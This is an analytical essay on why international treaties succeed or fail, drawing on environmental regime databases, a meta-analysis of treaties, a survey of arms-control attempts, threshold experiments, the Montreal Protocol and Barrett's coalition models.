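In the Oslo-Seattle data, all but one of the routes to high effectiveness include a good understanding of the problem. The exception combines powerful pushers with strong institutions. Poor understanding appears in six of the nine routes to low effectiveness. In the database, good understanding appears in all the routes to high compliance and to improvement in the problem. No other factor is as consistent as good understanding, which helps with both malign and benign problems. But a regime can still fail in many ways even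 when everyone understands the problem.

Some of these routes rest on only two or three cases, and the results depend on where the researcher draws the line between yes and no. Hindsight may also affect experts' judgments. For example, an expert who knows that the ozone regime succeeded may remember the science of the 1980s as more settled than it seemed to the negotiators.

Regimes can produce knowledge as well as depend on it. In the Oslo-Seattle data, a regime's own contribution to knowledge correlated more strongly with changed behaviour than any other factor did, with an average correlation of 0.59. Causation could run both ways, because governments that take a problem seriously are more likely to pay for research. Still, the correlation is a reason not to dismiss an agreement that begins with little more than joint monitoring and scientific assessment.

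### When powerful pushers help

The two projects' findings about power first seemed to conflict. In the Oslo-Seattle data, regimes changed behaviour more when pushers were stronger than laggards, but in the database, stronger pushers were associated with slightly worse results.

Breitmeier and colleagues partly resolved this by separating hard problems from easy ones. The correlation between pusher power and the regime's contribution to compliance was 0.53 where the parties' interests were most incompatible and −0.14 where interests largely converged. This makes sense, because laggards with opposing interests will not act unless somebody with leverage makes them, and parties that already agree need no pushing. The Oslo-Seattle team had also concluded that pusher power helps mainly with malign problems.

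This finding is uncertain. A correlation of 0.53 means that pusher power accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation in compliance scores, and Breitmeier and colleagues do not mark it as statistically significant. The correlation between pusher power and improvement in the problem itself was only 0.09 for the hardest problems and −0.51 for the easiest. The negative correlation is statistically significant and unexpected. Perhaps experts give a regime less credit when strong states were going to act anyway.

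A more serious difficulty, reported in a footnote, is that the pattern reversed when Breitmeier and colleagues measured malignancy by the parties' incentive to defect. That incentive is much closer to the usual definition of a malign problem than incompatible interests are. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that powerful pushers help when states want different things, not that they help when states want the same thing but are each tempted to cheat.

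The effect of voting rules also seems to depend on power. Underdal found that moving from consensus to majority voting improves results mainly, and perhaps only, where pushers are already the stronger side. A majority rule helps them turn their existing strength into formal decisions.

### The declines that the models missed

Because both projects recorded major turning points, Breitmeier and colleagues could test whether the same factors account for change within a regime over time. The model identified 72% of the increases in changed behaviour in the Oslo-Seattle data and about 80% of the increases on both measures in the database. But in the database it also predicted far too many improvements, and only 41% of the predicted improvements in compliance took place.

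The model predicted no decline correctly. On three of the four measures, no regime declined between one period and the next, so every decline the model predicted was a false alarm. On the fourth, the regime's contribution to improving the problem, some regimes declined and the model missed them all.

The factors in the model may be the wrong ones for predicting decline. Governments seldom lose knowledge once they have it, and voting rules seldom become stricter, so a model built from such factors will mostly predict improvement. A regime may end because of a change of government, a new technology or an unrelated dispute, and the model includes none of these. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about withdrawal or breakout, because a high score on all the favourable factors is no evidence that an agreement will last. Researchers have also had few declines to learn from.

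### Enforcement across six fields of law

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues studied treaties with methods from medicine, where researchers pool many trials to see whether a treatment works. Hoffman told Nautilus, a science magazine, that the team searched about 24,000 records. They found 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries, and 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of results.

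Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, their summary for policymakers, report the results for six fields:

| Field | Pooled result |
|---|---|
| Trade and finance | Consistent evidence of the intended effects |
| Environment | No measurable effect |
| Human rights | No measurable effect |
| Humanitarian crises | No measurable effect |
| Maritime issues | No measurable effect |
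| Security | No measurable effect |

Some treaties were even associated with harm. The studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, and the main postwar trade agreement to less trade. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

These results seem to contradict the more positive findings from the environmental databases, but a treaty with no measurable effect may still have had one. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade either have not worked or have not been studied rigorously enough to show that they did. An average can also hide a few strong successes among many weak treaties. Young noticed a similar divide within environmental research: political scientists who study cases in depth tend to find that regimes matter,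 while economists who work with numbers tend to doubt it. Some of the disagreement is about method, since the databases rely on expert judgement about cause and effect and the meta-analysis relies on statistical estimates.

Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because reaching consensus among many governments weakens the rules. Poirier and Hoffman describe this pattern as only suggestive. They also found larger effects when studies measured from the date of signature rather than from ratification or entry into force. They take this as a sign that negotiation itself changes what governments regard as normal, but it could equally mean that governments sign when they are about to change their policies anyway.

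Hoffman and colleagues studied treaties outside trade and finance, comparing those with and without mechanisms for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were associated with larger effects.

In the regimes database, by contrast, enforcement works about as well as the management approach, which Chayes and Chayes prefer and which helps states comply instead of punishing them. Both studies could be right, for several reasons, although they seem to give opposite answers.

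The two studies made different comparisons. Hoffman and colleagues asked whether treaties with enforcement do better than treaties without it, and the four mechanisms they examined did not include help for struggling members. Breitmeier and colleagues compared enforcement with help. If enforcement and help both work better than doing nothing, that would explain both results.

They also covered different fields. The meta-analysis pools environmental treaties with those on human rights, security and other matters. A government that mistreats its own citizens does no direct harm to the other parties, so they have little reason to retaliate. Formal penalties may therefore matter more under human rights treaties than in a fishery, where the neighbours can overfish in return.

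The database also did not show that the management and enforcement approaches are equally good. In one of the compliance models, Breitmeier and colleagues estimated the effect of the management approach at 0.65 with a standard error of 1.71. The 95% confidence interval runs from dividing the odds of high compliance by about fifteen to multiplying them by more than fifty, which is too wide to tell whether management helps or hurts. They call the contest between the two approaches undecided, and add that most of their results for improvement in the problem lean towards enforcement.

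Neither study can fully separate the effect of a penalty from the motives of the states that agreed to it, because governments may accept sanctions only in treaties they already intend to keep. Hoffman's team also planned, in the protocol for their review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, to count "naming and shaming" as enforcement along with fines and legal penalties, so "enforcement" can refer to measures of very different strength. Enforcement deserves serious consideration in any new treaty, but the evidence does not show that negotiators should choose it instead of assistance.

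Breitmeier and colleagues did find that one design feature, deep and dense (demanding and detailed) rules, was correlated with better results on both of their measures, at 0.40 for compliance and 0.33 for improvement in the problem. The compliance correlation does not refute the suspicion that states comply mainly with undemanding rules, because the compliance score already includes the regime's causal role. A rule that required nothing new would score low however faithfully states obeyed it.

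### Forty-four attempts to control weapons

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) is the closest arms-control counterpart to these projects, but it is a historical survey with no statistics. Lamberth and Scharre studied earlier attempts at arms control to judge the prospects for limits on military AI. They think success depends on how desirable and how feasible control is.

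Arms control is desirable when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. "Horrible" includes needless suffering, harm to civilians and the danger of upsetting the military balance. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, but states have been much more willing to give up chemical weapons because those are less useful in war. Whether control is feasible depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states are able to keep it, whether others can check that they do, and how many states have to agree.

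Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, the longer report behind the article, list 44 attempts and rate the result of each. Their ratings fall into six broad groups:

| Result | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, sometimes with exceptions | 25 | Blinding lasers, chemical weapons, weapons in Antarctica |
| Mixed or partial | 4 | Incendiary weapons, missile exports |
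| Short-lived | 3 | The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 |
| Collapsed after the Cold War | 3 | Missile defences, medium-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, submarine warfare, bombing of undefended cities |
| Unknown | 3 | Ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows |

Four of the six failures were rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances and banned it in others. The 1899 ban on poison gas covered only gas from projectiles, so Germany could claim it was acting legally when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. Another rule required submarines to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship. Germany tried at first to comply in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship.

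The Second World War is a closer comparison. The main powers largely kept to a rule of "no gas" on the battlefield, which nobody could misunderstand or break by accident. Britain and Germany also began the war by trying to spare each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers lost their way and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the two sides stopped trying to spare each other's cities.

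Simplicity alone does not determine whether an agreement succeeds. The medieval Church's simple ban on the crossbow failed, while several of the American and Soviet missile treaties held for years despite being complicated. Lamberth and Scharre point out that those treaties needed only two parties and that they limited what each side built in peacetime, so the rules did not have to survive the pressures of battle.

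They can also cite systematic evidence for the view that fear of retaliation makes states follow the rules. The political scientist James Morrow studied breaches of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. In the Second World War, Germany used poison gas only against people who could not retaliate with it.

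In their weapons survey, Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success. They cite the informal Australia Group, whose members restrict exports useful for making chemical and biological weapons. Breitmeier and colleagues similarly find almost no link between binding rules and compliance in the environmental data, and problems improved less where rules were binding. One possible reason is that governments accept weaker terms when the terms will bind them.

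The survey has weaknesses that the environmental projects tried to avoid. The same people proposed the criteria and rated the results, with no independent coder. The units are uneven, since five rounds of nuclear arms treaties count as one attempt, while land mines count as two. Japan's control of firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, which lasted about 250 years, counts as a success although it was a ruler's order to his own subjects. The ratings were also made before five countries left the mine ban.

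### Why the two records do not add up

Excluding three attempts with unknown results, 25 of 41 attempts to control weapons (61%) succeeded. In the Oslo-Seattle project, 50% of cases changed behaviour and 35% helped to solve the problem. Does this mean that states are better at controlling weapons than pollution?

The two percentages measure different things. Scharre and Lamberth count an attempt as successful if states held back, whatever the reason. The Oslo-Seattle coders asked how far behaviour differed from what it would have been without the regime. No state has put weapons on the moon, but it is far from clear that any would have without the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. A ban like this is a complete success by Scharre and Lamberth's standard but might score close to zero by the Oslo-Seattle one.

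None of these datasets scores a broad range of environmental and arms-control agreements on one scale. The Oslo-Seattle project includes nuclear non-proliferation, but one security regime cannot represent them all. Hoffman and colleagues do combine environmental and security treaties in one meta-analysis, by converting every result into a Z-statistic, which measures how far an estimated effect is from zero relative to its uncertainty. It does not measure how hard the problem was or how close the parties came to the best outcome they could have reached together.

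This research therefore doesn't show whether one field succeeds more often than the other, or whether malignancy does more damage in security than in fisheries. Nor can we use it to estimate how the odds of 19 to 1 and 1 to 8 would change for a treaty on missiles or computer chips. Some effects might even reverse. Better knowledge helps nearly everywhere in the environmental data, but with weapons it can help or hinder agreement. States can give up a weapon more easily once they learn it is of little use, but restraint becomes much harder if they learn it could win a war.

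A common scale would be hard to build even with unlimited data, because the effectiveness score compares what an agreement achieved with the best joint outcome. States that share a sea can jointly do better with an agreement than without one, and so can rivals who both fear an accidental war. But if rivals care only about their lead over each other, no outcome is jointly better than having no agreement, and calculating the score would require dividing by zero.

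## Judging whether the parties see the same threat

In the comparisons of environmental regimes, a good understanding of the problem turned up in nearly every route to success. The coders gave understanding a single score, but a government can understand one side of a danger and know little about another. Suppose two countries lie in a valley below an ageing dam that a third country runs. Whether there is "a clearly perceived threat" depends on six things that an analyst can check separately:

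1. Severity: how many people a flood would kill.
2. Certainty: how likely the dam is to fail at all.
3. Cause: whether high water or bad concrete is weakening it.
4. Danger point: the water level at which it would burst.
5. Harm to the decisive parties: whether anyone in the country that runs the dam lives downstream.
6. Agreement: whether all three governments would give the same answers to these questions.

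A frightening flood map helps the countries judge only how severe the threat is. But experiments suggest that the danger point can determine whether they cooperate.

### A danger point that nobody can locate

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play a game for money in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend and €20 in reserve. A player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. The chips stood for cuts in emissions, though nobody told the players this. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost about €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and made personal pledges, none of them binding.

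Eight of the ten groups that knew they needed exactly 150 chips and knew the size of the loss avoided it. So did all ten groups that knew the number but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. Another 20 groups knew only that the number lay between 100 and 200, and that a spinning wheel would pick it after they had bought their chips. None of them avoided the loss. Sixteen had bought too few chips to have any chance, and the other four had at most a 20% chance. On average, these 20 groups had proposed a target of about 167 chips, higher than the groups that knew the number, but bought fewer than 80.

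The players' incentives explain the collapse. If the required total is 150 chips and the nine others buy 15 each, the last player can complete the total for €6 and avoid losing €15. No one gains by buying less as long as the others buy their share. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, and it resembles the arms race in which each rival would keep to a limit if it were sure the other would.

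If the number of chips needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays, so she gets €0.20 for a chip that may cost €1, while the group as a whole gets €2. Everyone would be better off if everyone bought the expensive chips, but each player does better by leaving them to others. If all ten players buy only cheap chips, they reach 100 at most, which is too few to reduce the risk, and then even a cheap chip costs more than it returns to its buyer. The coordination problem has become a free-rider problem, even though the disaster would be just as bad.

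By the same reasoning, an expensive chip is worth buying only if €15 divided by the width of the uncertain range is at least €0.95, so the range can be no wider than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this limit with five ranges and 100 students for each.

| Chips needed | Groups, out of ten, that made themselves safe | Players who kept their pledges |
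|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of escape. The results in the first and last rows match those of the 2012 paper so closely that they probably come from the same sessions rather than from a replication.

A later experiment found a smaller effect. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, put 240 people into groups of six and let them contribute money over ten rounds. When groups knew the danger point was $120, 90% contributed enough. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, 30% reached $120. Other groups started with that same wide range but learned halfway through that it had narrowed. Of those told it was now between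 $108 and $132, 70% reached $120, compared with 40% of those told it was between $84 and $156. With ten groups per version, the difference between 70% and 30% could be chance, although learning the $108 to $132 range clearly raised contributions in the later rounds. Only 20% of the groups given that range contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

Cooperation did not collapse in this version. Groups facing the widest range gave $101 on average, close to the $107 that was best for them jointly. Complete safety would have cost them more than it was worth. The harm from an unknown danger point therefore depends on the costs and the rules of the game.

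The implications for governments are less clear. *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, by Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, compared 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference with 140 business students. Both groups began with similar expectations about warming, but the policymakers revised theirs less after seeing the scientific forecasts. A broader analysis by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer found significant differences between political elites and ordinary citizens in only 19 of 162 experimental comparisons. In *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) caution that this may not yet show that the two groups respond alike, because researchers need more experiments in which the treatment has an effect on at least one group.

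Even if diplomats behaved like students, the game would leave out much of what divides states. The Magdeburg players had equal budgets, faced equal losses, and had no voters or industries to answer to. Nobody could dispute the size of the loss or commission a rival estimate of the danger point. In effect, the experimenters imposed agreement about the threat from the start. The experiments are good evidence that an unknown danger point can prevent cooperation among people who agree about everything else, but they do not show that governments will cooperate once scientists find the danger point.

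### What nobody had proved about ozone in 1987

The Montreal Protocol is a good test because governments signed it before scientists had settled most of these questions. *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick 2005), written by the chief American negotiator, describes the sequence. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, two scientists at the University of Michigan, proposed that chlorine in the upper atmosphere could set off a chain reaction that destroys ozone, but very little chlorine seemed to reach that height. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified CFCs as a source. CFCs do not break down lower in the atmosphere, so they drift upwards until radiation splits them and releases their chlorine.

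The United States and some other countries soon banned CFCs in spray cans, but the forecasts of ozone loss did not converge. In 1976, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual loss of 7.5%, which it later raised to 16.5%, while a British government report cast doubt on the value of such figures (Jacobs, 1980, *New assessments of ozone depletion*). The academy then lowered its estimate to between 5 and 9% in 1982 and between 2 and 4% in 1984 (NJIT, *Additional Dates of Interest*). In March 1985, when the forecast losses were at their lowest, governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which provided for research but set no limits on CFCs.

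Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over part of Antarctica was about 40% below its level in the 1960s. American and Japanese satellites had not raised the alarm, because their operators had programmed them to discard readings so far below the predicted range. Negotiations on limits began in December 1986, and governments signed the protocol on 16 September 1987. By Benedick's account and the chronology of the research, five things were still unproved or unknown that day:

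- Ozone loss outside Antarctica. Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes. A NASA scientist had reported a 4% loss from satellite data in June, but a panel was still reviewing it.
- Loss in the near future. At existing emission levels, the models predicted no global depletion for at least twenty years.
- More ultraviolet radiation at ground level. The few measurements available showed less of it.
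- The cause of the Antarctic hole. Most scientists considered it an anomaly, and it might have been natural.
- The danger point. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled without visible effect before the collapse began, at about two parts per billion. By the time anyone worked this out, the concentration was about three.

On the day the delegates signed the Montreal Protocol, an American research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide was high. NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, counts this among the most compelling evidence that man-made chemicals were responsible. The expedition's project scientist, Tuck (2017), recalls in *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on* that its results had an immediate impact on the Montreal meeting, but Benedick dates the first announcement of preliminary results to about two weeks after the signing. On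 2 October, NASA scientists still thought it premature to speculate about what the hole meant for the rest of the world, according to The Press (1987), a New Zealand newspaper. Early news may have reached some delegates, but they could not have based the treaty on a completed analysis.

That came in March 1988, when the review panel reported losses of 1.7 to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere and blamed CFCs. The public had already seen a higher figure in Time's *A Breath of Fresh Air*, a report on the signing, which stated that as much as 7% of the ozone layer was gone.

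Proof was therefore unnecessary, but at least one decisive government had to believe that its own country was in danger. Papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that the American cabinet was divided, and that some members questioned the science. In May 1987 the president's Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical, estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut in CFCs would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, and that a further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers," but six days later he approved the stronger position. The archive says his change of mind is something of a mystery, and Benedick gives much of the credit to the secretary of state, George Shultz. Still, the council had by then estimated how many Americans a speculative change in the atmosphere could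 kill.

Other governments disagreed. The European Community led the opposition to controls, joined by Japan and the Soviet Union, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem". The remark had some basis, since skin cancer mainly affects people with pale skin. The UN Environment Programme's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) later gave poorer countries their own reasons for concern. It estimated that each 1% of ozone loss would blind 100,000 more people worldwide through cataracts, and warned of damage to crops and fisheries.

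The governments did share a body of evidence. About 150 scientists of various nationalities had produced a joint assessment of nearly 1,100 pages, which gave the negotiators a common account of what researchers did and did not know. The protocol also required the parties to reassess its controls starting in 1990, and at least every four years after that, so a government could sign without accepting that the most alarming forecast was right.

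Montreal is consistent with the threshold experiments, because governments that did not know the danger point agreed on limits that were too weak. They promised to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Two years after that promise, UNEP calculated that even if every country complied, chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double over the next century, whereas closing the Antarctic hole would take something like a complete phase-out. Governments moved towards a phase-out only after the findings of 1988. The later cuts cannot be attributed to the science alone, because by then governments also had better substitutes and the protocol's restrictions on trade with outsiders. Barrett and Dannenberg regard those trade restrictions as a replacement for the deterrent that a known danger point would provide.

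### Accidents and near misses

Three nuclear accidents and one near-war give limited support to some people's hope that a shock will persuade governments when forecasts can't.

| Shock | Who suffered or was in danger | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Both superpowers, and much of the world | A Moscow–Washington hotline in June 1963 and a partial nuclear test ban that August |
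| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Mainly the plant's American neighbours | No treaty; voluntary international safety reviews from 1982 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet citizens and, through fallout, much of Europe | Two conventions within five months, on early warning and on assistance |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Mainly Japan | A non-binding action plan |

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a reactor partly melted down. About 140,000 people left the area, although little radiation escaped. Several foreign governments studied the accident, and nuclear authorities abroad changed their training and emergency plans. These governments had no obvious reason to negotiate a treaty, because the United States could fix the failings at its plants by itself.

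The Soviet government at first kept quiet about the Chernobyl accident, and the outside world learned of it two days later, when workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation. Governments across Europe could see that the accident had harmed their own people and that no treaty had obliged the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours.

Fukushima received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, so severity cannot explain the different outcomes. Most of the harm from Fukushima stayed in Japan, and the conventions on warning and assistance already existed. The remaining issue was the safety of each country's own reactors, and binding rules on it would have intruded much further into domestic affairs than those conventions did.

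According to one popular explanation, what is already in place before a shock matters more than the shock itself. This draws on the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that policy changes when an undeniable problem, a workable remedy and favourable politics come together. The response to Chernobyl fits this explanation well. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had technical experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty. Creating a new forum during the Cold War might have taken years.

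But the same agency existed in 1979 and 2011, when no treaty followed. The World Health Organization existed when COVID-19 began, and governments still needed more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which they adopted in 2025 without the United States and without direct powers of enforcement. The ozone case also fits the theory poorly. In March 1985 governments had a forum, a draft and years of research, yet they could not agree on limits until thirty months later. In the meantime, scientists found the ozone hole, and in September 1986, NJIT notes, DuPont and a major industry lobby came out in favour of limits on CFCs. The discovery and the change in industry's position came so close together that nobody can tell how much each contributed to the agreement.

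A standing institution probably speeds up agreement once the main governments want to agree, but these cases give little reason to think that it makes them want to. The cases are also a handful of famous episodes, too few to show which causes matter most. The agreements that came quickly also demanded little. The Chernobyl conventions required governments to report accidents and arranged for them to help each other, but did not require them to close any reactors. The hotline limited no weapons, and the 1963 test ban, which diplomats had been discussing since 1958, left the superpowers free to test underground. A shock may make a modest agreement easier to reach without doing the same for a demanding one.

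### Agreement without a disaster, and a known danger without much restraint

Governments have also reached agreements with no disaster to prompt them. In 1959 twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to keep military bases and weapons tests out of Antarctica. The states active there could foresee a contest for territory but had not yet invested much in one, so they gave up little by agreeing. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit. These cases show that a shock is not necessary, at least for an agreement made early, when the parties have little to give up.

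Climate change is the opposite case. Governments accept that greenhouse gases cause warming and that severe warming would be disastrous, and they have met regularly for more than thirty years. Young still classes the climate regime as a relative failure. At Copenhagen in 2009, governments named 2°C of warming as the limit. A year later they were discussing 1.5°C, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 mentions both. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that no scientific consensus identifies 2°C as the danger point, and that the Paris pledges fell short of the goal, much as pledges do in laboratory experiments.

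Barrett and Dannenberg argue that climate negotiations become a free-rider problem because the danger point is unknown. That explanation is plausible but incomplete. In their game, doing one's share cost €6 and prevented a loss of €15. The United States, by contrast, expected to lose from Kyoto even with full compliance. Knowing the danger point precisely would not have changed that unless crossing it threatened the country with a much larger loss. Harm to the decisive parties therefore has to be judged separately from harm to the world, and governments citing the same science can disagree about how much those parties would suffer.

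### Mistaking a severe danger for a shared one

Parties to a proposed treaty can agree that a danger is terrible and still see different threats, and the usual error in judging the treaty is to overlook this. In 1946 American and Soviet leaders both knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city. The Americans feared that others would build bombs in secret, so they wanted inspection in place before they gave up their own. The Soviets had no bombs yet, feared the American monopoly, and wanted the American bombs destroyed first. More vivid evidence of the bomb's effects would not have settled the dispute, and might have made each side hold to its position more firmly.

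Public declarations are a poor guide to what governments believe. When Bosetti and colleagues questioned policymakers at the Paris conference, their median estimate of the chance of keeping warming below 2°C was only 8%, yet the conference adopted a goal of staying "well below" that level. Representatives of vulnerable countries and emerging economies expected more extreme warming than others did. A negotiator can privately ask similar questions about each part of the threat and compare the answers of the governments whose consent matters most. Actions a government has already taken at its own expense are also evidence of what it believes. For example, the United States banned CFC spray cans about a decade before the Montreal Protocol.

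If the answers differ, more briefings may not bring them closer. In Paris, the active negotiators moved less towards the scientific forecasts than the other policymakers did. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to depart from their country's official position. But policymakers did move somewhat closer to the forecasts when they saw each climate model's estimate as well as the overall range.

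## Identifying whose agreement is decisive

Only some governments can make an agreement fail by staying out. A government is decisive if the agreement would not achieve its purpose without it, even if everyone else kept the rules perfectly. Size alone does not make a government decisive.

Suppose five countries discharge 50, 30, 10, 5 and 5 tonnes of waste a year into a lake, where the fish will recover if the total stays below 35 tonnes. The country discharging 50 tonnes is decisive, because the fish will die even if the other four stop completely. The country discharging 30 tonnes could not defeat the agreement alone, but it could together with any one of the three smaller dischargers. If the 10-tonne country's discharge doubles every five years, it will reach 40 tonnes in ten years, and that country will become decisive too. An agreement meant to last twenty years therefore needs its consent,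 which may be easier to get before it builds the new factories. Even a country that discharges nothing may matter if the polluting factories could move there.

It is usually easy to tell who can defeat an agreement's purpose today, but much harder to predict who else could become able to during its life. In 1949 American intelligence analysts thought the most likely date for a Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one within months. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, gave President Kennedy a study naming eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually built one, as did Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list. Asterisk attributes the pessimism of the time partly to an assumption that the barriers were technical. Denis Healey, later Britain's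 defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to build a bomb had yet resisted the temptation, but several soon did. A country's ability to defeat an agreement is a reason to seek its consent, but does not mean that it will refuse.

### A coalition of four among a hundred countries

One country's agreement is decisive for the lake because the discharges are unequal. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) instead considers a case in which all countries are alike and nobody can force any of them to join.

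Suppose there are 100 equal countries. A country that exercises restraint loses 3.5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. No country will act alone, since it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. Countries that join a treaty choose together what is best for them as a group, and they keep their promises. Countries outside the treaty each do what is best for themselves, so they don't exercise restraint.

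| Countries showing restraint | Net gain of each member | Gain of each outsider | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 386 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 482.5 |
| 100 | 96.5 | (none) | 9,650 |

In a treaty with three members, each would pay 3.5 for a benefit of 3, so the three would agree to do nothing. With four members, each pays 3.5 for a benefit of 4 and comes out 0.5 ahead. If one of the four left, the other three would do nothing and the country that left would end with 0 instead of 0.5, so nobody leaves.

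A fifth country already gets 4 at no cost. Joining would raise its benefit to 5 but cost it 3.5, leaving only 1.5, so it stays out. Economists call a coalition internally stable when no member gains by leaving and externally stable when no outsider gains by joining, as *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) explains. The coalition of four meets both conditions, yet it achieves only 386 of a possible 9,650, which would give it an effectiveness score of 0.04.

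Each of the four stays because its departure would end the whole arrangement. If one country left a treaty of all 100, the other 99 would continue because they would still gain 95.5 each, and the country that left would be 2.5 better off. Others would then have the same reason to leave, until only four remained. With four members, an outsider gains 4 and a member gains 0.5, so every country would rather be an outsider. Barrett finds that if countries have to decide in turn, the first 96 refuse and leave the work to the last four.

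In general, the stable number is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. If restraint cost 89.5 instead of 3.5, 90 countries would join and achieve 90% of the possible gain, but the possible gain would be only 1,050. Barrett concludes that treaties of this kind attract nearly everyone only when there is little to gain from them.

Real treaties often have far more than four members. To reconcile this with the model, Barrett's later article, *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that governments can get everyone to sign by asking for little. Every party then free rides by doing too little, and the long list of members hides it. This is plausible, but it means that nobody can test the theory just by counting members. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) adds that economists came to expect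 small coalitions because of particular worked examples. Forecasts should therefore not use the number four, but the question of what the other countries would do if one left still applies to real negotiations.

### Minimum participation and trade restrictions

The minimum number of ratifications that a treaty requires can also affect who joins. In the example, a minimum of four would assure each of the four countries that it will not have to show restraint alone. In principle, a minimum of 100 would make every country decisive and lead all of them to join, because any country that refused would lose the whole 96.5.

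But the threat is hard to believe. If 99 countries had ratified and one refused, the 99 could each gain 95.5 by dropping the clause and going ahead, so the country holding out can expect them to do so. If governments stick to a demanding clause, they may get no treaty, as with the nuclear test ban. Barrett notes that most treaties have more parties than their clause requires. He suggests that the clause usually helps willing states act together and does little to stop free riding.

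Trade restrictions change the incentives to join. Suppose that trade between any two of the 100 countries is worth 0.1 to each, and that the treaty bans trade between members and outsiders. Apart from trade, joining still leaves a country 2.5 worse off. A country that joins also gains trade with the members and loses trade with the outsiders. When 20 others have joined, a newcomer would gain 2 in trade and lose 7.9, so it stays out. When 63 others have joined, it would gain 6.3 and lose 3.6. The net trade gain of 2.7 is more than the 2.5 it loses by joining, so it joins, and so does every country after it.

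The free-rider problem has become a coordination problem, in which either everyone joins or everyone stays out. A minimum-participation clause is now much more useful, because if the treaty takes effect only at 64 members, no country risks being stuck in a small bloc that has cut off most of its own trade. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) also finds that linking trade to a shared benefit produces, at best, a coordination game.

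The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals between parties and non-parties. Such restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders may doubt that they will last. Barrett thinks the protocol's threat to restrict trade was believable because the parties feared that production would move abroad, which the restrictions guarded against. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other parties threatened to restrict its trade, and this worked. Compensating poorer countries for their costs made the threat look fairer.

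Montreal was also an easy case, since Barrett thinks every industrial country, not only the United States, would have gained from a unilateral ban. The trade restrictions mattered mainly for poorer countries and for keeping production from moving. For climate change, *Earth stewardship* describes a proposal by the economist William Nordhaus for members to give each other trade benefits that outsiders do not get. But making almost anything releases greenhouse gases, and in 1999 Barrett thought it virtually impossible to calculate the emissions from making each traded good. The European Union has since introduced a carbon levy on a few imports, such as steel and cement, so he was too pessimistic about simple materials. He also worried, more broadly, in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

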